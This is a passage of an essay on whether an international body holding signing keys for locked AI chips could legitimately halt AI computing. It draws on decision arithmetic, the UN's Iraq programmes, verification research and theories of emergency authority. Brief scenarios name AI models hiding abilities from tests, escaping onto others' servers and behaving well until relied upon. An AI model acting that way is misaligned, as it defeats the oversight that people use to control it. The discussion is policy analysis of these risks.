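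In the paper's model, each person's estimate of a step's value is the true value plus a random error. If the step is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of *n* people takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

provided their errors are independent. Suppose that a new AI system is dangerous and each of five developers has a 10 percent chance of judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, even though each developer is right nine times out of ten and wants only what is best for everyone.

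The curse also works in reverse when a step needs everyone's consent, because any one party can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who would have been released from the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. In Buterin's design, any of the three bodies can halt computing by withholding its signature. If AI is safe and each body independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly withholding, the chance of a needless halt is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent. If computing stopped only when at least two withheld, the chance would fall to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.

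That improvement makes it more likely that a real danger will be missed. Buterin's rule misses one only if all three bodies wrongly sign, which happens once in a thousand cases (0.1³). The two-body rule misses one whenever at least two wrongly sign, which happens 28 times as often.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead | Chance that a safe system stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
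| One body decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Computing stops if any one of three bodies withholds | 0.1% | 27% |
| Computing stops if two of three bodies withhold | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With these numbers, leaving the decision to companies almost never wastes an opportunity but lets through two dangers in five. The two-body rule lets through far fewer dangers and causes only slightly more needless stops. Bostrom and colleagues likewise find that a majority vote does nearly as well as it would if the voters knew the true value, because one extreme judgement cannot decide the result.

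The 10 percent rates are invented, however, and under Buterin's scheme the bodies would have to sign every week. Suppose each body wrongly withholds its signature in only one week in a thousand, perhaps because it has lost its key. Three bodies have 156 chances a year to do this, so the chance of at least one needless stop in a year is about 14 percent. If a stop required two bodies to withhold in the same week, the chance would be about 1 in 6,400. A stop caused by a lost key might last only a week, but a hospital could not schedule surgery around it.

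### Errors that people share

Real decision-makers often make the same mistakes. If three bodies rely on the same tests, a model that can hide its abilities from those tests will fool all three, so their agreement is worth much less than three separate investigations. If everyone always reached the same judgement, every figure in the table would become 10 percent. The companies would then let through fewer dangerous systems than before, but the two-body rule would have no advantage over them. If everyone shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, dangerous systems would go ahead 25 percent of the time under company control and 6.4 percent of the time under the two-body rule.

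Competition connects developers' decisions in a more worrying way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two players racing to build artificial general intelligence. The more a player fears catastrophe, the sooner it will launch, provided it thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. So the most worried developer may race the hardest. The paper treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but it results from what the players expect of each other and would occur even if neither made random errors.

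*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people often overstate the curse by applying it to agents who already allow for their own fallibility. Bostrom and colleagues agree that such agents can largely escape it. In one of their examples, each of four careful agents should act only if her estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Similarly, a developer that noticed four competent rivals holding back could demand stronger evidence before it launched. But in a race it would expect to lose ground by waiting, so it has a reason not to.

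*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and history partly supports it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. Such cases are a good reason to protect an engineer who publishes a warning about her employer. But society could have survived Ellsberg being wrong, so cases like his are a poor reason to let one company launch a system that its rivals think might kill everyone.

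### How many lives each mistake costs

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a one-year halt would lead to about 600,000 more deaths, equal to about 0.007 percent of the 8.3 billion people now alive. If the halt also reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.007 percentage points, or about one chance in 14,000, it would save as many people now alive, on average, as would die because of it.

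The threshold stays low even if AI would do much more good. If AI could prevent every death in the world, 60 million people would die during a year's halt who could have been saved, and a reduction in extinction risk of about 0.7 percentage points would still offset their deaths. Suppose the risk is 5 percent and a year of safety research removes a tenth of it, one of the rates in Bostrom's timing paper. That reduction of 0.5 points is about 70 times the original threshold of 0.007. But if researchers made no progress during the halt, it would only postpone the danger, and no reduction in risk would offset the 600,000 deaths.

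Founders can use the same arithmetic to choose between the signature rules. With 10 percent error rates, the two-body rule causes about 24 fewer needless halts than Buterin's rule in every 100 reviews of safe AI, but it misses nearly 3 more dangers in every 100 reviews of dangerous AI. Suppose that each missed danger has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, which is 830 million expected deaths, and that each needless halt lasts a year and causes 600,000 deaths. Buterin's rule then leads to fewer expected deaths if the danger is real in more than about one review in 155.

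That seems to favour Buterin, but the case for letting one body stop everything weakens as the bodies get better at judging danger. If each were wrong in only 1 percent of its judgements, the two-body rule would lead to fewer deaths as long as the danger was real in no more than about one review in 15.

These sums leave out future generations, whose loss would make extinction far worse. They also count deaths rather than years of life, which overstates the harm of the halt because people who die of disease tend to be older than average. But they understate that harm by leaving out patients who would lose AI services they already use, as well as lost income and jobs. They also treat the halt itself as safe, although it might lead rival countries to accuse each other of cheating.

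More fundamentally, nobody can measure a change of 0.007 percentage points in the risk of extinction, so a halt body could defend almost any halt by asserting that it had reduced the risk by that much, and could repeat the claim every year. The calculation shows that one mistake could be vastly worse than the other, but officials cannot use it to judge whether a particular alarm is credible. Founders would therefore need to set a standard of evidence before the first alarm.

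### Two international operations in Iraq

How often a halt body would make mistakes depends partly on how well international bodies work. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American-led invasion of 2003, the United Nations ran a relief programme and weapons inspections in Iraq. The relief programme went badly wrong in ways that a halt body might repeat, but the inspectors often understood Iraq better than powerful governments did.

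Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil despite international sanctions if the money went on food, medicine and other humanitarian goods. Saddam Hussein's government demanded secret surcharges from oil buyers and kickbacks from suppliers. Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, led the official inquiry, the Independent Inquiry Committee. Its report *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) estimates that Iraq made $10.2 billion in illicit income while the Programme ran. About $1.8 billion came from surcharges and kickbacks, and the other $8.4 billion from oil that Iraq sold outside the Programme, which UN inspectors had no mandate to examine. According to a UN press release on the inquiry's final report, more than 2,000 companies took part in the bribes and kickbacks.

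UN staff sent at least 70 customs reports warning of suspicious prices to the Security Council committee that oversaw the sanctions, but the committee seems to have held up only one of the contracts over its price. The committee needed consensus to act, which let members protect their friends. The United States tolerated illegal trade with Jordan and Turkey but not with Syria, while Russia and France were reluctant to act against Syria. Once Syria joined the Security Council in 2002, it could block any inquiry itself.

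Buchanan and Keohane cite the oil-for-food scandal as a failure of integrity, because the UN was enforcing sanctions in public while its members let favoured countries evade them. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that neither the Security Council nor the UN's permanent staff was clearly in command, which made it easy for everyone to avoid responsibility. Similarly, if three halt bodies had equal powers, each might expect the other two to investigate. Buterin's all-or-nothing lock would prevent one kind of favouritism. But about four-fifths of Iraq's illicit income came from outside the system inspectors were watching, and a country could likewise evade a halt by stockpiling chips without the lock.

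The Programme did keep nutrition and health in Iraq above minimum standards, and it helped to keep Saddam from rebuilding his weapons. Its failure does not make a strong case for trusting companies instead, since the inquiry found that most of the corruption took place among private companies that Iraq's government manipulated.

The weapons inspectors had a much better record. Mathews (2004), then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called their work "a rather striking international success" in the speech *WMD and the United Nations*. Between 1991 and 1998, they found and eliminated most, if not all, of Iraq's unconventional weapons and weapons factories, despite constant obstruction. They discovered Iraq's most secret programme, for biological weapons, through patient detective work.

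Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that three months of intrusive inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, according to a United Nations record of the meeting. The chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, said he needed months, not years, to finish his work. The invasion began two weeks later. Kerr reports in *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* that the CIA's adviser told the Senate in October 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear programme after the 1991 war.

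So American and British intelligence had been wrong, and the inspectors had been largely right. The first inspection commission also cost only $25–30 million a year, while the American search for weapons after the invasion cost about $900 million in roughly its first year. The inspectors did well partly because they gathered their own evidence from interviews, purchasing records and technical analysis, so they did not simply repeat national governments' errors. A halt body with its own investigators could have the same advantage.

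But being right did not let the inspectors prevent the war. Mathews thinks their greatest weakness was in the Security Council, where Iraq played the permanent members off against each other until inspections stopped in 1998. Under Buterin's design, a halt body would have the opposite problem, because it could act on its own judgement, right or wrong, without persuading any government. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, from UNMOVIC, the commission Blix led, adds that the inspectors gained the power to go anywhere at any time after a military defeat, and that this is unlikely to be a model for others. China and the United States would have to let inspectors in voluntarily.

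### Whether anyone could check a halt

A halt does little good if some developers secretly carry on. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under such conditions before. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that countries could probably verify many agreements, given enough political will. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras, but most of the technical methods that Scher and Thiergart describe would need years of development first. Buterin also proposes random inspections to check for his lock.

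Research is much harder to monitor than large data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every such group of chips in the world. As a hypothetical example, if secret research tripled the efficiency of algorithms each year, it would cancel out a 90 percent cut in computing power in about two years.

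Scher lists 28 ways to discourage or detect banned research, including rewards for whistle-blowers, auditors inside companies and sting operations. Criminal penalties might cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though Scher calls this figure speculative. A legal power to inspect is not enough by itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

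Verification also gets harder as a pause goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop advancing their AI while their chip stocks keep doubling every six months. The more chips a country has, the faster it could catch up if it cheated, which leaves its rival less time to respond. In Gan's example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frontier if it cheated at the start of the pause, but under 6 if it cheated after two years. For the first 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs less than either country gains from the pause, so both can gain from keeping the agreement.

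The limit depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last 31.8 months, but if it were twice as expensive, the agreement could not work at all. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact figures are not a reliable basis for planning. Still, Gan's 18.9-month limit would cover one year but not the full two that Buterin has in mind at most. A lock on new chips might extend the limit, but only if countries could not stockpile chips that lack the lock.

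These difficulties weaken the case for premise 4, because a halt that only honest developers obeyed could let dishonest ones take the lead. Buterin himself warns that when people try to slow technology, whoever cheats most will get ahead, although he grants that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have succeeded so far. The best reply is that a cheat with a few thousand hidden chips would usually move more slowly than today's developers, but this reply weakens with each month the halt continues.

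### A temporary power that lasts

Buterin's warning that the centre can be the source of risk applies even to a halt that everyone obeys. If one company misjudges a danger, its rivals or a government may notice and correct it, but a single authority that wrongly stops AI everywhere affects everyone at once. Nobody would still be running the systems that might have provided evidence of the mistake, so a needless halt could look successful for years. The three keys would also attract criminals and hostile governments, since anyone who could threaten one body into withholding its signature could hold the world's AI services to ransom.

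If officials never admitted the mistake, a temporary halt could become permanent. By the earlier arithmetic, a ten-year halt would lead to about six million deaths, and a reduction in extinction risk of about 0.07 percentage points would offset even that. The more serious objection to permanent control is that three unelected bodies would keep power over everyone else that they were given for an emergency.

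Few treaties specify when such a power should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys major agreements on weapons and the environment and finds that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. For AI, Finke suggests a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Any country could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke also expects that some people might try to keep the limits after AI had become safe.

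Pauses can end on time. In 1974 American biologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms, and in February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, set the rules for resuming it. With several of the treaties in Finke's survey, the problem was instead that members left too soon. Japan gave notice to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

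When a treaty lapses, countries are free to do what it prohibited, but under Buterin's lock, every locked chip would stop within about a week if the three signing bodies dissolved. Frequent renewals would not solve this either, since the UN authorised Oil-for-Food for only six months at a time and the Programme still ran until 2003.

A safer design would build a date into the chips after which they would run without signatures. Officials could not then keep the power just by doing nothing. The date might arrive during a real emergency, so the treaty could allow an extension, but only if most member governments signed it.

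## Whether an emergency can excuse weak authority

An expiry date limits how long a halt body can keep its power, but it does not explain why anyone should obey the body before then. Suppose the companies are poorly accountable to the people they endanger, and a halt body would make better decisions. On Simmons's distinction, those facts might justify having the body without giving it a right to command any particular operator.

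An emergency might supply some of the missing authority. After a motorway crash, a bystander may start directing the traffic. Even drivers who would have let their own lane go first have a reason to stop when she raises her hand, because the police have not arrived and cars will collide if everyone follows a different plan. This gives her the authority to direct traffic until the police arrive, but not to search anyone's car.

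### Safety as the foundation

Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, goes much further. He argues that legitimacy has two levels. *Foundational legitimacy* requires a government to keep its citizens safe and to be able to go on doing so. Safety here includes securing food and water and preventing avoidable catastrophes. *Contingent legitimacy* requires a government to use its power in ways that its subjects can accept. What people accept has changed over the centuries, from royal descent to elections and individual rights, but they have always needed safety.

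A government can usually meet both requirements. In an emergency, though, elections or property rights may stop it from protecting people. Mittiga then puts safety first, because nobody can enjoy rights for long in a society that has collapsed. He points out that democracies already do this, as when Abraham Lincoln suspended basic legal protections during the American Civil War and when many governments delayed elections and restricted movement during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mittiga concludes that if democratic procedures prevent adequate action on climate change, legitimacy may require a more authoritarian approach, such as censoring climate denial or overturning a referendum against a carbon tax. He says he is warning about where delay could lead, not endorsing authoritarianism.

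Mittiga also suggests that emergency measures should be necessary, have a reasonable chance of working, and go no further than the threat requires. In his view, a government cannot rely on the emergency argument if it is the source of the danger. He thinks Chile's government was in that position in 2019, when it sent militarised police against student protests over metro fares and then declared martial law.

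A defender of the halt body could make the same argument about AI, but it would prove less than the defender needs. Mittiga deliberately leaves aside whether legitimacy creates a duty to obey, so a halt body could be legitimate in his sense even if an operator who thought the alarm was false had no duty to shut down. His argument is also about governments. If the United States can stop a dangerous project in California, its duty to keep Americans safe is a reason to use the powers it has, and only indirectly a reason to give new ones to an international body.

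In *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of Mittiga's later book, Brinkmann (2025) notes that the theory's implications for international institutions are unclear. The theory also seems to make Bangladesh's government illegitimate for failing to stop a danger that Bangladesh did little to cause. Peru would be in the same position if an American model escaped human control. This could be an argument for a halt body, which might give Peruvians the protection their own government cannot. But it would be odd to create the body for their sake and give them no say in it.

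Brinkmann's more damaging objection is that safety and acceptability are hard to separate. Every society tolerates some crime and disorder, and how much it should tolerate depends on what its citizens find acceptable. Likewise, nobody can say whether a 2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe makes people unsafe without first deciding how much risk they should accept. If safety depends on the public's view of acceptable risk, it cannot simply override that view. The objection matters less once a model is copying itself across the internet and disabling hospitals, since hardly anyone would call that safe.

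### Who declares the emergency

If an emergency relaxes the rules, whoever can declare an emergency can relax the rules they themselves must follow. Mittiga discusses the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when a situation is exceptional. A halt body that gained power by announcing a danger would have an ongoing incentive to find dangers.

In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, Lazar and Wallace (2025) answer Mittiga by distinguishing a crisis from a legal emergency. Anyone can proclaim a crisis, but only the proper authority can declare an emergency, which changes what officials may lawfully do. Emergency powers exist for urgent, sudden and temporary dangers that leave a legislature no time to act. Climate change is urgent, but "there is time to make laws". People who want emergency powers to deal with it therefore believe that democracies will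 not act, rather than that they cannot.

Lazar and Wallace add that legislatures and courts still supervise emergency powers in a constitutional democracy. Officials act first, and others then decide whether to ratify those actions. Leaders who use these powers to get around a stubborn parliament set a dangerous precedent that later leaders can use for their own causes. In Weimar Germany, presidents invoked emergency powers so often that rule by decree came to seem normal, which made it easier for Hitler to use them in 1933.

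In his reply, *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, Mittiga (2025) calls it ad hoc to require that an emergency be sudden. He imagines that scientists find an asteroid likely to hit the Earth by the end of the century, and that only decades of work, beginning immediately, could prevent disaster. He would call this an emergency although it is neither sudden nor brief. He also asks who the proper authorities are if the fossil fuel industry has captured the governments. To address this, he proposes giving legal power to citizens' climate assemblies. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) observes that fossil fuel interests can capture autocracies as well as democracies. AI companies could likewise capture a halt body that took over decisions about AI.

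An asteroid decades away can be as grave a danger as a sudden one, but it leaves time to pass laws, so it does not justify bypassing the legislature. For AI, the difference between slow and sudden dangers separates founding a halt body from using it. Governments fit locks to chips years ahead, on the basis of a forecast, and can do so through ordinary laws and treaties. A model that escaped last night is a sudden danger, and stopping it might take only a short time. Lazar and Wallace's standard would therefore allow an emergency power that legislatures had created beforehand, but not one that founders took because legislatures were slow.

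Ignoring consent can also make people less safe. Poscharsky (2024) objects in *Democratic Legitimacy despite climate Emergency* that rulers need the right information to protect people, so safety cannot be the only foundation of legitimacy. Lazar and Wallace describe Chinese officials who turn off air pollution monitors when readings rise. A halt body would similarly depend on engineers to report near misses, and they might keep quiet if a report could close their employer for a year. Poscharsky also summarises Austrup's reply to Mittiga in *Realist climate action*, which warns that rulers who disregard their citizens' preferences risk disobedience and even revolt. Under an AI halt, people would probably disobey by hiding chips.

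### How the setting changes the standard

Emergency is one of the circumstances that can affect what an institution must do to be legitimate. Maffettone and Ulas name three, which are how critical the institution's function is, its stage of development, and what motivates the people and governments involved. They illustrate these with the World Health Organization, Europe's economic and monetary union, and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. On their account, two institutions with the same features could differ in legitimacy because they operate in different settings. Langvatn (2025), in *What Is It We Disagree about When We Disagree about the Legitimacy*, also attributes much of the concept's variability to differences in institutional context.

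A halt body's critical function counts in its favour when the danger is real, but its stage of development matters just as much. Governments can easily reject a bad design before any chip has a lock. Once the locks are installed, governments might have to tolerate the design, because the chips would stop without the signing bodies. The standard for legitimacy should therefore be highest when the body is founded.

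The safeguards the body needs depend on why governments join it. A government that fears a catastrophe has a reason to keep the rules even when they put it at a disadvantage, while one that wants to hold back a rival will look for exemptions. If the American and Chinese governments joined mainly to hold back a rival, other members would need more inspection rights and more say in decisions than they would in a body of allies worried about catastrophe.

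### Permission given in advance

In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), Buchanan and Keohane worked out how countries could authorise emergency military intervention before they needed it. The UN Security Council had failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda, and any permanent member could veto an intervention. Buchanan and Keohane considered the Council legitimate, but thought others could sometimes act when it failed to.

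Under their scheme, an elected government that feared a coup would sign a contract with a group of other democracies, authorising them to intervene if violence removed it from power or caused atrocities it could not control. Buchanan and Keohane treat the government as signing on behalf of its people, so coup leaders could not cancel the permission, though the elected government could do so at any time. Nine of the Security Council's fifteen members could also void the contract, with no veto.

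The guarantors' leaders answer to their own voters, who may care little about foreigners, so the scheme adds other checks. Before acting, the guarantors must discuss every option, including peaceful ones, and let doubters question them. Afterwards, an independent body must have free access to the country and publish a report on what the intervention did and whether the original case for it was credible. But the proposal does not specify who pays for mistakes, so a family whose home the troops wrongly destroyed might get nothing beyond the public report.

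| Part of the scheme | Military intervention | Equivalent for an AI halt | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance permission | The elected government of the country at risk | The legislature of each country with AI data centres | Well for democracies, badly for China |
| Trigger | Violence that the government cannot control | An event that outsiders can verify, such as a model running on servers it has broken into | Partly, since some dangers may give no visible sign |
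| Debate beforehand | Doubtful states question the guarantors | Governments and developers question the evidence | Well if there are days to spare, badly if there are hours |
| Review afterwards | An independent body visits the country | Independent experts examine the evidence behind the alarm | Partly, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen |
| Cancellation | By the elected government, at any time | By a legislature, after a notice period | Badly |
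| Power to void | Nine of fifteen Security Council members, with no veto | A majority of member governments, with no veto | Well |
| Payment for error | Not specified | A fund that members pay into beforehand | The treaty would have to add it |

China is the hardest case because Buchanan and Keohane offer their contract only to elected governments, so that dictators cannot use it to get foreign protection against their own people. A halt body could hardly leave China out, but the Chinese government's signature would not count as its people's permission in the sense Buchanan and Keohane intend. It would be closer to a signature on an arms control treaty, which can restrain a government without showing that its citizens agree.

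A right to cancel is poorly suited to a halt agreement because a government might withdraw on the day of an alarm to protect its own leading company. A notice period of several months would prevent this, but it would also bind a newly elected parliament to a promise it wanted to break. The contract on intervention mostly avoids this problem because a government that withdraws from it gives up its own protection, whereas one that withdraws from a halt may endanger everyone else.

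A halt also affects people whose governments have not agreed to it. A clinic in Bolivia that rents computing from a Brazilian data centre would lose its service because Brazil had agreed to a halt. Brazil can permit the data centre's shutdown, but it cannot consent for the clinic's patients. Bolivia should at least have a right to take part in the review, and the clinic should have a claim on the fund.

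Buchanan and Keohane suggest that a country might sign because it expects an uninvited intervention and wants to choose who intervenes. A small country with large data centres could similarly prefer an agreed shutdown to a foreign attack on them. They also suggest other states could make signing a condition of trade membership. This would produce more signatures, but each would be weaker evidence of free consent.

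Lazar and Wallace give an example of advance agreement from British Columbia, Canada. After provincial officials sidelined local expertise during wildfires, the Tsilhqot'in Nation demanded a different system. Indigenous, local and provincial governments can now agree on plans and practise them before an emergency, with each power going to whichever government can best use it. Local people might plan evacuations, for example, while the province moves supplies. The system is new and untested, but it answers the complaint that emergencies leave no time for deliberation, because the governments deliberate in advance.

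### What waiting could cost

Governments need years to negotiate a careful agreement, and they might lose the ability to restrain AI before they finish. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways this could happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

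Such a model is much harder to control after training than before. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips can run it, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Better algorithms also make control harder, because they let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Barnett cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 100 in about 6.3 years at the slower rate, or about 1.7 years at the faster rate.

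Delay would also increase the power a halt body needed. The agreement Barnett describes would ban large training runs but let people go on using existing models, so hospitals would keep their AI services. That is much easier to justify than cutting off 90 to 99 percent of the world's AI computing. Once a catastrophically dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to monitor how people used even small groups of chips. If a more powerful institution needs stronger authorisation, as Scherz argues, governments that wait to secure it may end up needing more than they would have needed at the start.

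Barnett says that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. But because this warning has no known deadline, a halt body's founders could use it every year to excuse the same bad design.

Barnett himself recommends measures far milder than a halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, pay for research on monitoring, and make developers report their models' capabilities. He also wants the United States and China to begin sharing information. National governments could do much of this through ordinary laws while negotiating over who should be able to order a halt.

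A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these steps could matter. Suppose that governments have a 10 percent chance of losing the option to halt in each year they wait. If they spend three years designing a better halt body, the chance that they can still use it is 73 percent (0.9³). The better body would have to be at least 37 percent more valuable than one they could create immediately to justify the wait. If the preparatory steps cut the yearly chance of loss to 3 percent, the chance of still having the option after three years would be 91 percent, and a 10 percent improvement would be enough. The danger of waiting is therefore a better argument for preparing now than for founding a body without consent.

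Even preparations for a halt need some justification to outsiders. Barnett would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent computing from large data centres. He would also keep chipmaking equipment away from countries that seemed unlikely to cooperate. A university in Lima might then depend permanently on a foreign company for computing. Peru has a fair claim to guaranteed access in return.

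### Conditions for provisional authority

These arguments support *provisional authority*, which is more than an excuse for acting but less than a full right to rule. People accept it for a limited time and on stated conditions, because better authorisation is not yet available. A halt body would have this authority only if five conditions were met.

The trigger should be an event that outsiders can check. A trigger of "unacceptable risk" would let the body halt almost anything, whereas investigators could test whether a model is running on servers that its developer does not control. A narrow trigger would miss some dangers, such as a model that behaves well until millions of people depend on it, and ordinary testing laws would have to deal with those. Buchanan and Keohane add in a footnote that nobody has even a weak duty to comply with an order that plainly contradicts the institution's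 purpose or violates the most basic rights. A halt over a trade dispute would be such an order.

The expiry date should come early, perhaps after 30 days, and only someone outside the body should be able to postpone it. Independent reviewers should examine the evidence officials had at the time. An alarm can be reasonable and still turn out false, as when a school evacuates because of a smell of gas and the fire brigade finds no leak.

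People who lose from a halt should also receive compensation, as Nozick's argument requires, even if no official was at fault. If the money came from the halt body's own budget, officials might ignore a real danger to protect their salaries. Member governments could instead pay into a fund according to national income.

Finally, the body should have a duty to seek fuller consent while the halt lasts. It would have to present its evidence to the members' legislatures, invite other countries to join, and accept their answers, since it could not make them agree.

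Together, these conditions would give an operator some reason to comply even if she thought the alarm was false. Her legislature would have approved the procedure, the halt would be short, she could contest it before independent reviewers, and she would receive compensation for her losses. An operator in a country that had never accepted the treaty would lack the most important of these reasons, his legislature's approval. The body might still be justified in stopping his system if it were dangerous, but it would be much harder to argue that he had a duty to obey.

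### When the body renews its own halt

Suppose a model escapes, the halt body stops most AI computing for 30 days, and on the last day it extends the halt for another 30. The trigger was genuine and the first halt was lawful. But the expiry date no longer limits the halt, because the officials deciding whether it was a mistake are the ones who would have to admit it. They could also cite the original escape at every renewal.

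Having an outside panel decide on renewals could make a needless halt much shorter. Suppose a halt is no longer needed but comes up for renewal every month. If the body has a 95 percent chance of wrongly renewing it each time, the halt would last another 20 months on average. If an outside panel decided instead, with a 50 percent chance of wrongly renewing it each time, the average would be two months.

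Frequent outside review risks ending a halt too soon. If the danger lasted a year and the panel had a 95 percent chance of correctly renewing the halt at each review, the halt would have only a 57 percent chance of surviving 11 monthly reviews. With a review every three months, the chance would be 86 percent, but a needless halt would last six months on average instead of two. One compromise is a short first halt, when the evidence is weakest, followed by longer extensions that need larger majorities of member governments.

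The Roman Republic separated these roles. As Mittiga describes it, the Senate regularly assessed a dictator's powers and decided whether to renew them. He contrasts this with the American state of emergency over terrorism, which had lasted 20 years when he wrote. Terrorism was too vague a threat for anyone to say when the emergency was over. An escaped model is more definite, but "AI that might escape" would be as vague as terrorism. A halt should therefore be renewed only for the event that prompted it, and a new danger should require a new decision.

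Repeated renewals also remove the excuse for acting without better authorisation. Legislatures may have no time to vote on the first day of an emergency, but after a year of renewals they have had enough. If they have not voted because the body never asked them to, it has broken its duty to seek consent and should lose its power to continue.

The hardest case is one in which the body asks for an extension, the legislatures examine the evidence and refuse, and the officials still believe that restarting the machines could kill everyone. If they are right, they could be justified in keeping a particular dangerous system switched off, just as the bystander at the crash could be justified in blocking a lane that the police had mistakenly reopened. But drivers would need to see the danger for themselves before stopping for her, because they would no longer have any reason to take her word over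 the police's.
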